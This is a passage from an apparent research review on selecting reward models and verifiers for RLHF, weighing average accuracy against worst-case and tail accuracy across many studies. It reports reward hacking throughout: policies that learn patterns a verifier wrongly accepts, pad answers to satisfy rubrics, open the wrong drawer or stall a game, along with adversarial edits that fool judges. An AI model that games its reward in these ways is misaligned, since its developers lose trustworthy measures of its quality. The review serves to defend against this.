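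Another of their measurements is closer to tail accuracy. They collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and measured how often the response that a judge scored highest was correct. This predicted the Arena scores less well than ordinary accuracy on the same responses. This measurement may be a poor match for the outcome, because voters do not always prefer correct answers and DPO exploits the judge less than reinforcement learning does.

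The choice of test data mattered more than the choice of quantile. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark that also measures average accuracy, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Similarly, most of the reversal that Chen and colleagues found with RETA came from changing the test responses and the oracle.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Average accuracy would be a safe criterion if judges with the same accuracy always produced policies of about the same quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models. They trained all ten from Llama-3-instruct-8B but flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model served in turn as the oracle, with the other nine as judges, which gave 90 judge-oracle pairs.

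They then optimized one starting policy against each model, using both best-of-N and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with no KL penalty. They measured success as the true gain from optimizing against the judge divided by the gain from optimizing directly against the oracle.

More accurate judges tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But policies from judges of similar accuracy could differ widely. Under PPO, the most accurate judge had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52. A judge that always produced the best policy would score 1, and one that always produced the second-best would score 0.5.

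Wen and colleagues also derived the relationship that would hold if the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine the result exactly. With a 75% accurate judge, for example, half of any gain in score would be a gain in true quality. Several of the measured results did not fit this relationship. In one set of best-of-N runs, true quality hardly fell as optimization increased. In another set, with a different oracle, it fell for nearly every judge, although some judge-oracle pairs in the two sets had similar accuracy. Average accuracy cannot explain this difference because it measures only how often the judge and the oracle agree, which stays the same if they swap roles.

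Wen and colleagues did not measure worst-case accuracy, so none of this shows that it would have predicted better. They did vary the test responses, and the results gave mixed support to the idea that a judge's accuracy should be measured on the responses the policy will produce.

Testing on responses from the policy's own model did not consistently help. For best-of-N, the rank correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses and 0.75 with the benchmark's original ones. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. The PPO difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so this experiment does not show that sampling from the reference policy is worth the extra work.

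The quality of the test responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and one of the best responses with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the judge's accuracy among good responses matters more. This supports matching the test to the optimization budget. But Wen and colleagues ranked the responses by the oracle's score, while tail accuracy ranks them by the judge's score. A bad response that the judge scores too highly ranks low by the oracle's score, so it would not appear among their best responses.

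Their results by category also make the lowest-category result harder to interpret. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with success on mathematics, while accuracy in the other categories correlated at 0.34 at most. For PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15, lower than for any other category. If training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on the others, low accuracy in one category may reduce performance in other categories rather than in that one.

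Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed number of human comparisons, the benefit was small for best-of-N and not significant for PPO.

The design probably makes a worst-case measure look less useful than it is. Randomly flipped labels mostly make a reward model noisier and are unlikely to create the rare, consistent errors on which average and worst-case accuracy disagree most. Random errors also did little harm in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The oracle was another reward model from the same family, so the experiment could not detect errors shared by all ten.

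In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmark designs that predict how far true quality falls behind the judge's score. They recommend test pairs whose responses differ mainly in correctness, many comparisons per prompt, and responses from a variety of models. They also warn against focusing too much on predicting overoptimization, because the designs that tracked it most closely were worse at predicting some measures of final quality. That makes sense, because a judge that hardly changes the policy causes little overoptimization but also little improvement. The recommendations are for improving a benchmark's average score, and they don't show whether the minimum or the tail of the scores would work better.

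### A harder average test

If a good enough average test already predicts the outcome of training, a developer has little reason to estimate a worst case. The strongest evidence that an average test can do this comes from Malik and colleagues. Their benchmark consists mostly of new prompts from real users, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. They tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with its average result on the tasks.

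The correlation covers judges ranging from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two judges near the top. Best-of-16 also optimizes only lightly, so the one-in-1,000 flaw would lower a judge's result very little in this test.

The results for reinforcement learning were less clear. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models as the judge. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a comparable model trained by DPO averaged 60.3. The worst-scoring judges produced worse policies, but judges with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Within that range, a developer who chose the judge with the higher average benchmark score would have gained almost nothing.

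Some judges with high benchmark scores did much worse. They were built on a different base model from the policy's, or their training prompts did not match those used in PPO. Mismatched base models hurt performance most, and a smaller KL penalty did not fix this. Other benchmarks had the same difficulty predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of the model itself.

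These are real reversals between average accuracy and the outcome of training, but their cause is unknown. The mismatched judges might make more errors on the responses that this particular policy gives. If so, an accuracy test on the reachable set could have revealed the problem. They might instead order the responses well but give scores from which the policy learns slowly, in which case no accuracy measure would help. Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

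For each judge, they report the best checkpoint from runs with several settings, which also hides some of the damage that worst-case accuracy is meant to predict. If true quality rises and then collapses, the reported result is the peak. That is reasonable for a developer who has a reliable oracle and can stop training in time. Without such an oracle, two judges with the same peak could lead to very different final policies, and the published comparison would show a tie.

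### Verifiers with higher accuracy

The clearest case of a more accurate judge leading to a worse training outcome involves verifiers for mathematics. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that match answers by fixed rules with language models that check them. The programs often rejected right answers in an unfamiliar format, and the language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Fine-tuning a language model for the task improved its accuracy on that set but also made it easier to fool. During reinforcement learning, the policy found patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted, and the reward rose without a matching rise in correctness.

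A developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked the fine-tuned verifier. Worst-case accuracy is designed to catch this kind of error, because the patterns were too rare in ordinary answers to affect the average, but the policy could make them common. The study shows that average accuracy failed, but it did not compute worst-case accuracy over a reachable set, so it does not show that this criterion would have succeeded. The criterion might also have been too pessimistic for some policies, since in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a policy that had never seen such strings in fine-tuning did not learn to exploit a vulnerable judge.

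More accurate verifiers do not always turn out worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A verifier checked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The runs differed only in which of two language models was the verifier. Three stronger models from different companies served as the oracle.

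| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the oracle before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the oracle before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the oracle rejected during training, medicine | from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
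| Newly credited criteria that the oracle rejected during training, science | from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Training against the less accurate verifier led to far more hacking. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316, and its score was still rising at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way.

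Average accuracy gave the right answer here, but the result cannot show whether a worst-case measure would do better, because almost any standard ranks the two verifiers in the same order. In both subjects, five of the candidates that Mahmoud and colleagues considered rank the same by agreement as by wrongly credited criteria. These over-scoring errors did the most damage per learning step in Arunkumar and colleagues' audit. A useful test would need a verifier that makes fewer errors than another but over-scores more often.

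The table also shows that the verifiers' error rates before training understate the errors the policy learns to exploit. The share of newly credited criteria that the oracle rejected was three to six times the share that the verifier had wrongly credited at the start. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the starting rate covers all criteria and the later one covers only those that the verifier judged a response to have newly satisfied. But the increase was by a similar factor for both verifiers, which helps explain why their order stayed the same. Both verifiers also made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. When judges have the same weaknesses and differ only in how often they err, average and worst-case accuracy should usually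 rank them the same way.

Even training against the better verifier did not guarantee a better policy. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. Neither criterion would detect this decline if the oracle graded by the rubric, because the rubric omitted the qualities that got worse.

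### Failures that grow while success rises

Luo and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of a judge's average accuracy with its effect on one particular failure. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The main judge was Robometer, a reward model that outputs a probability of success given eight video frames and an instruction. The simulator served as the oracle because it records exactly which drawers moved. A wrong-object failure is an attempt that opens the upper drawer further without completing the task.

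In 512 attempts before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time, and otherwise failed in some other way, usually by making little progress. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time, which Luo and colleagues report as an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.850. The rate fell to 53.9%, barely above chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

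The average hid the problem because wrong-object failures were a small part of all failures. If λ is their share, then

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · A(other)

where each A is the judge's accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure of that kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object ones, so λ is 0.17. Accuracy against the other failures was 91.4%, and 0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% gives 85%. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been 76%.

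Luo and colleagues then used PPO to train the policy on each of several rewards and tested each trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
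| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training against Robometer appeared to work when judged only by the success rate. The same thing happened on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per policy, wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts for the starting policy, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on true completion.

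The tilt rule explains the result. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, both far above the average of 0.32 over all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

#### Predicting the failure before training

This suggests a test that needs only the starting policy. A developer runs the policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the candidate judge. The judge fails if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with. The test used 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040.

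Luo and colleagues applied the criterion in nine studies, five with drawers and four in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube rather than a decoy. In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the only alternative to a wrong stack was a correct one. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under training on the true outcome.

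| Task | Judge | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object failures before and after | Difference from true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer with its published training recipe | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, another starting policy | Robometer | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Robometer with other objects put back | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
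| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | Robometer | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in second position, near-red decoy | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | Robometer with other objects put back | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

The prediction was right in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made it before training in all but the two drawer studies with plain Robometer. The stacking results are the most impressive, because training with the same judge made the failure much more common with one arrangement of cubes and eliminated it with another. Nobody could have predicted both results from a single accuracy figure for Robometer.

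"Other objects put back" is a corrected version of the judge. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the video frames again, and gives the new frames to Robometer. An attempt that only opened the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts.

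The original and corrected versions can also be compared as two candidate judges. The corrected one does better on the test and leads to a better training outcome. It would probably have higher average accuracy too, because lower scores for wrong-object failures make those pairs easier to order. Average accuracy could rise from 85% to about 93% at most. The two criteria therefore probably rank these judges the same way, but a developer could not have learned from average accuracy alone that the original was unsafe to use.

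#### Measures of the tail

Luo and colleagues also came close to measuring tail accuracy. They pooled 20,992 attempts by another starting policy and by policies trained from it, and looked at those that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the top 16 attempts and 156 of the top 256. Robometer's average accuracy on pairs from the same pool was 81.3%. A small verifier they had trained on simulator labels had no failures among its top 16 and two among its top 256.

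The training results matched the ranking by tail accuracy. From that starting policy, training against the verifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, while training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. This is limited evidence for the criterion. Most of the pooled attempts came from policies that had already been trained, so the tail figures were not a prediction made before training. The verifier's average accuracy over all failures was also not published, so the verifier may have been the better judge by that measure too.

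A more direct comparison of predictors used a simpler form of training, in which the robot's policy stayed fixed and a selector learned which of 24 noise sequences to feed it. For the drawer task with Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those failures increased, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC. The AUROC here measures only successes against wrong-object failures, so the comparison does not test the overall AUROC of 0.850. It also appears to rest on five training runs, and with so few points, a correlation of 0.80 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

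Broader support comes from 26 settings across both tasks and two judges, where the growth in wrong-object failures that the tilt predicted had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual growth. But Luo and colleagues made these predictions by setting the strength of the tilt to match each run's actual gain in score, which a developer would not know beforehand.

#### Limits of the robot evidence

The test can detect only one kind of failure, specified in advance, so it would miss failures that nobody had thought of and those too rare to appear in a few hundred attempts. Wrong-object failures made up 14–20% of the starting policies' attempts, so they were far more common than the one-in-1,000 errors that make worst-case estimation hard. The nine studies also share judges and starting policies, so their results are not independent.

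A developer also has to know which attempts the failure can replace. In these tasks, it could replace either every attempt or only the correct stacks. No one appears to have run the same test before training a language model on a comparable set of judges. Shapira and colleagues applied the same rule to language models, but only to sycophancy.

The test estimates what training against one judge will do to one class of responses, which is closer to harmful growth than to worst-case accuracy. The stacking results suggest that this is an advantage, because a worst case over every policy within the budget would include one that always stacks the decoy, even with the arrangements in which training eliminated that failure.

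### Agreements, reversals and untested cases

The table compares the studies by the measure that came closest to worst-case accuracy. If training against the judge with higher average accuracy gives a worse outcome, that is evidence against using average accuracy to choose a judge, but it supports using worst-case accuracy only if worst-case accuracy would have ranked the judges correctly.

| Study | Closest measure to the criterion | Rankings | Not tested |
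|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Lowest accuracy over six categories of prompts and pairs | Agreed on the best judge. Reversed three near-ties, each time in favour of the judge that gave the better policy | Reachable responses, online reinforcement learning |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on responses of different quality | Judges of similar accuracy gave different policies | A worst-case ranking, rare consistent errors |
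| Kim and colleagues | Benchmark designs that predict overoptimization | No ranking by worst case | Whether a minimum or a tail improves on a better average |
| Malik and colleagues | None | Average accuracy predicted best-of-16 well. Some high-scoring judges did badly in PPO | Accuracy on the policy's own responses, damage after the best checkpoint |
| *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* | Exploitation of the verifier during training | The more accurate verifier was easier to hack | Whether worst-case accuracy would have predicted this |
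| Mahmoud and colleagues | Rate of over-scoring errors | Agreed, and training confirmed the order | Verifiers that the two measures rank differently |
| Luo and colleagues | Average score of a named failure compared with its competitors | High average accuracy hid a failure that grew. The test was right in nine of nine studies | Two judges in opposite orders, unnamed failures, language models |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality of the top-scored quarter of responses | Reversed, mostly because the test responses and oracle changed | The outcome of training |

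## Using the criterion to select a judge

A developer who has estimated both average and tail accuracy still needs a rule for combining them. Some developers have published how they chose a judge, and they relied on averages. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, NVIDIA's researchers selected their reward model mainly by its score on RewardBench. They found that low-scoring reward models typically led to poor policies, but the top scorer did not necessarily lead to the best one. Their account mentions no worst-case or tail test. The Qwen team had also found, in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily mean a better policy. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues considered five language models as graders and chose the one whose judgments correlated best with those of three frontier models, with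 a correlation of 0.71.

Part of the problem may be the average that developers use. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy was between 73% and 76% and correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. A score that also took the models' reasoning into account correlated at 0.95. Tail accuracy therefore has to improve on the best available average, not just the most common one.

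### Three rules and three judges

The simplest rule is to choose the judge with the highest worst-case accuracy, or the lowest tail error, at the planned optimization budget. A developer can instead set a cap on tail error and choose the judge with the highest average accuracy among those that meet it. A compromise is to choose the judge with the highest weighted sum of average accuracy and tail accuracy.

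To see how these rules differ, suppose half of the reference policy's responses to every prompt are good and half are bad, and the developer has three candidate judges. The sharp judge gives its highest score to one kind of bad response, which makes up 1% of the output, but otherwise scores every good response above every bad one. The middle judge makes the same mistake on only 0.2% of responses. It ranks another 30% next, all good, and gives the rest the same low score. The cautious judge gives a high score to 10% of responses, all good, and the same low score to the rest.

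Average accuracy on random pairs is 99% for the sharp judge, 90% for the middle judge and 80% for the cautious one, counting a tie as half an error and a pair of equally good responses as correct. In the table, worst-case accuracy is calculated on the same pairs under a density-ratio cap of N, and tail error is the share of bad responses among the top-scoring 1/N of responses.

| N | Judge | Worst-case accuracy | Tail error | Good responses from best-of-N |
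|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sharp | 97% | 4% | 90% |
| 4 | Middle | 78% | 0.8% | 82% |
| 4 | Cautious | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 16 | Sharp | 91% | 16% | 85% |
| 16 | Middle | 74% | 3.2% | 97% |
| 16 | Cautious | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| 64 | Sharp | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| 64 | Middle | 72% | 12.8% | 88% |
| 64 | Cautious | 75% | 0% | 99.9% |

The judges' ranking at best-of-64 is the reverse of their ranking at best-of-4. The sharp judge does best up to N = 6, the middle judge from 7 to 23, and the cautious judge from 24 onwards. Average accuracy selects the sharp judge at every N.

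Maximizing worst-case accuracy alone selects the sharp judge at N = 16, where it does worst. The measure penalizes the middle judge for failing to separate some good responses from bad ones. This failure hardly matters at N = 16, because the draws almost always include a good response that this judge recognizes. Minimizing tail error alone selects the middle judge at N = 4 and the cautious one at N = 16. These choices lose 8 and 7 points, respectively.

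A developer who picks the judge with the highest average accuracy among those with at most 5% tail error gets the best judge at all three budgets. Giving average and tail accuracy equal weight produces the same choices. Both rules can fail with other settings. At N = 64, a 15% cap on tail error, or a weight of more than 57% on average accuracy, selects the middle judge instead of the cautious one. The cap is easier to set sensibly because a developer can say what share of bad responses is tolerable, while the weight has no such meaning.

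Real reward models also diverge as N grows. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) measured how closely the selected text overlapped with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset of scholarly writing, raising N from 1 draw to 64 lowered the overlap by 0.038 with InternLM2-Reward and by 0.022 with Skywork-Reward-V2. With another reward model, URM, the overlap rose on some of the short-form datasets, by at most 0.009. These differences are small, and they don't show whether a tail test would have predicted them.

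For reinforcement learning, the developer has to estimate the budget from earlier runs. NVIDIA's researchers trained for about 800 steps with no KL penalty, so their settings alone do not determine how far the policy would move.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can rank responses perfectly and still be a poor choice for training. Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. If good and bad responses are equally common and score 0.51 and 0.50, the variance is 0.000025, compared with 0.25 if they score 1 and 0. Low variance makes the policy gradient very small. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise true reward by a given amount, and the bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance. Other things equal, the 10,000-fold difference in variance makes the bound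 about 22 times as large for the judge that scores 0.51 and 0.50.

They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and another judge that orders almost every pair wrongly but produces it quickly. The accurate judge is slow because it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to give, while the inaccurate one is fast because it scores a single good response much higher than everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately.

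To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model as the oracle. They made a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the oracle's scores without changing their order. With all judges on the same scale, its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. Those five ordered only 59–66% of the policy's own responses correctly. True reward rose more slowly with the compressed judge than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one ordinary reward model did better than the oracle.

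After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and a broader accuracy measure had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of judges, one of them built to be slow, so they are weak evidence of how often an accurate judge trains a policy slowly in practice.

Over longer runs, accuracy mattered more. True reward levelled off sooner with an ordinary judge and could then fall. Accurate judges also typically left the policy closer to the reference policy for the same true reward. A slow judge therefore mainly adds computing time, while an inaccurate one can limit quality. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

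The objection also applies to average accuracy, which does not detect low variance either. Once the judges' scores are on a common scale, a developer can measure their variance on the reference policy's responses without labels and reject judges whose scores hardly vary.

### Timid judges

Tail error doesn't count good responses that score low, so it could favour a judge that gives low scores to too many good responses. The cautious judge, for example, fails to recognize four-fifths of the good responses, but its tail error at N = 16 is zero.

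A judge that is too cautious fails the criterion. If it recognizes fewer than 1/N of the responses as good, the top-scored 1/N must include some that it cannot tell apart, and its tail error rises. This is why the cautious judge's tail error is 33% at N = 4. If it recognizes at least 1/N of the responses to a prompt as good, best-of-N finds one of them at least 63% of the time. In Arunkumar and colleagues' audit, under-scoring errors also did less damage than over-scoring errors for each step that taught the model something.

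Timidity can do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy gradually stops giving good responses that earn no reward. A judge that recognizes only one style of answer may produce a policy that is usually right but always writes in that style. Average accuracy offers some protection because it counts a judge's failures to recognize good responses. The developer can also use the labelled sample to calculate how many good responses best-of-N would return with each judge, which measures timidity and over-scoring together.

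### Retesting, cost and leaked tests

A tail estimate applies only to the policy that supplied the responses, so each new policy needs a new test. Razin and colleagues show that a judge's usefulness depends on the starting policy even apart from rare errors. They construct two judges and two groups of equally good starting policies. Training with the first judge improves one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, and training with the second does the reverse. In experiments with four public reward models, the judge that produced the highest true reward also varied with the starting policy.

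Average accuracy also depends on the policy, but this is easy to miss because a public benchmark gives every developer the same ranking of judges. Retesting is therefore worth the extra work for an important training run, though it may not be for a small update to a model whose outputs have barely changed.

Compute is a stronger objection when the test samples many responses per prompt. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. The human-feedback stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* used batches of 128 with eight responses per prompt, or about 820,000 responses over 800 steps if the batch size counts prompts. A test of Coste and colleagues' size would generate about 15 times as many responses as that training run. Sampling 256 responses to each of the same 1,000 prompts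 would generate less than a third as many as the training run, and all candidate judges could share them. The criterion is practical at N = 16 or even 64, but for much heavier optimization a pilot run is likely to take less compute.

A published test can also become training data for the next judge, which could then score much better on that test and still be almost as easy to fool in another way. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model to resist gradient-guided token swaps, which replace the tokens that most affect its score. The success rate of that attack fell from 95.3% to 68.3%. But when the attacker used a language model to choose plausible replacement words, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

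A developer can publish the method and keep the responses private, because the responses depend on the policy and another developer has to sample from a different one anyway. Fixed collections of hacked responses, such as RewardHackBench, don't have this protection.

### Keeping the judge and limiting optimization

A developer can keep an accurate judge and optimize less against it. The sharp judge in the example does best at N = 6, where it returns a good response 93% of the time. Keeping it is the better choice if the developer cannot draw more than six responses, or if no other candidate exceeds 93% at any N the developer can use. Otherwise, the developer could get a higher rate by switching judges.

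A KL penalty may also make the final policy worse. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, Coste and colleagues trained reward models on preference data with a quarter of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop true quality from falling during training, and this made the final policy significantly worse. With an ensemble of five reward models, they needed a coefficient of only 0.01, which caused no notable loss in quality.

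Using best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning caps the density ratio at N. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the two for a text-to-image model. On some prompts, the best of 16 images from the original model, chosen by an off-the-shelf vision-language model, was about as good as one image from the trained model. Over all 398 prompts, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind when two automatic judges both had to accept the image. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original had missed in 128 tries. Best-of-16 therefore limits the damage a judge can do, but it fails on some of the hardest prompts and requires 16 images for every request.

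A developer can also limit the prompts used in training. NVIDIA's researchers found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts lowered performance on a mathematics competition by 2%. Limiting the prompts works better than switching judges when the judge's errors fall on prompts that the developer can identify in advance and cover with another reward.

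### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another option is to combine several judges and lower the reward when they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, true quality did not fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the average when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. All three methods ended with better results than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

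Hahami and colleagues derive these rules from their formula for uncertain rewards, −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]. If the plausible rewards r are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it becomes

μ − σ² / (2β)

so β also sets the size of the variance penalty. They suggest using the KL coefficient from training as β, which saves tuning a separate setting, but they report no experiments.

The shortcut can be very inaccurate when the scores are not normally distributed. In the earlier example, where eight reward models give a response 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the shortcut is close to the exact value at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.18, but the shortcut gives −0.40, far below the lowest score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

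Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used a similar idea to check policies rather than to train them. They sampled 100,000 reward functions that could explain a set of preferences over recorded games, then calculated how well each policy would do under every one. The fifth percentile of a policy's results is a form of value at risk, here a level that the policy should exceed with 95% probability.

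One of the seven policies tested in the video game Breakout never releases the ball. It scores no points but survives indefinitely, and the learned rewards tended to be higher for longer games. Its average predicted return was 6,256, the highest of the seven, while its fifth percentile was −135, the lowest. Selecting by the average would therefore have chosen a useless policy, whereas selecting by the fifth percentile would have ranked it last. For some other games, the sampled rewards were less useful for ranking policies.

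None of these methods can correct an error that every judge shares, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. In one set of results, subtracting the standard deviation from the average score raised the final reward from 0.04 to 0.24. Doubling the KL penalty with the plain average raised it from 0.04 to 1.50.

An ensemble is most likely to outperform a single selected judge when the candidates have different flaws and the developer can run several of them during training. If one member shared the sharp judge's flaw and another did not, taking the minimum of their scores would remove it. The developer can also treat the ensemble as another candidate and measure its tail error on the same labelled responses.

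### Repairing the judge

If every candidate has a high tail error, repairing one may be better than choosing among them. Tamber and colleagues repaired reward models by adversarial training, which adds altered responses to a model's training and penalizes the model for scoring them above the originals. Their combined method used typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text.

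The table compares two reward models with 3 billion parameters each, one trained in the ordinary way and the other by the combined method. In the first three attacks, the attacker succeeded by editing a bad response until it outscored a good one. For inserted sentences, any increase in the score of a good response counted as success. The figures in brackets are the average number of editing steps, with a failed attack counted as 512.

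| Measure | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark accuracy | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Success of simple character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Success of gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Success of plausible word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Success of inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The repaired judge had slightly lower average accuracy but was much harder to fool in most ways. Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, and a language model compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. At one KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained against the repaired judge in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained against the ordinary judge in 42.6%. At a second KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The remaining comparisons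 were ties.

A version with stronger adversarial training produced similar gains, even though its validation loss was worse than the ordinary judge's. Choosing by validation loss would have rejected a judge that led to a better policy. This supports testing how easily a judge is fooled. However, the advantage was small and was measured using another language model, and the attacks had no limit on distance from the reference policy. Policies trained against the repaired judges also tended to stay closer to the reference policy, which may explain part of the improvement.

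Some repairs change what the judge measures. To address the incomplete rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues had found, Ryu and colleagues kept the rubrics but added a precision score, the share of sentences in a response that are both necessary and factually correct. The new reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this score and rubric coverage, so a policy can no longer earn a high reward by adding irrelevant material.

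On a set of medical questions, the reference grader, a model, preferred the policy trained on coverage alone to the original policy only 10.6% of the time. It preferred the policy trained with the new reward 68.0% of the time, and coverage stayed about the same. Choosing a different grader would probably not have helped, since each one would have applied the same incomplete rubric. Fixing the reward is therefore better than choosing another grader when all the candidates share an omission that the developer can identify.

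Training a larger version of the same judge may also help. NVIDIA's researchers raised their reward model's benchmark score from 92.0 to 95.2 by increasing its size from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger versions did better on unfamiliar responses. But size is a poor guide when comparing different families of judges. On most of the flaws Liu and colleagues tested, a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than others with 3 and 8 billion.

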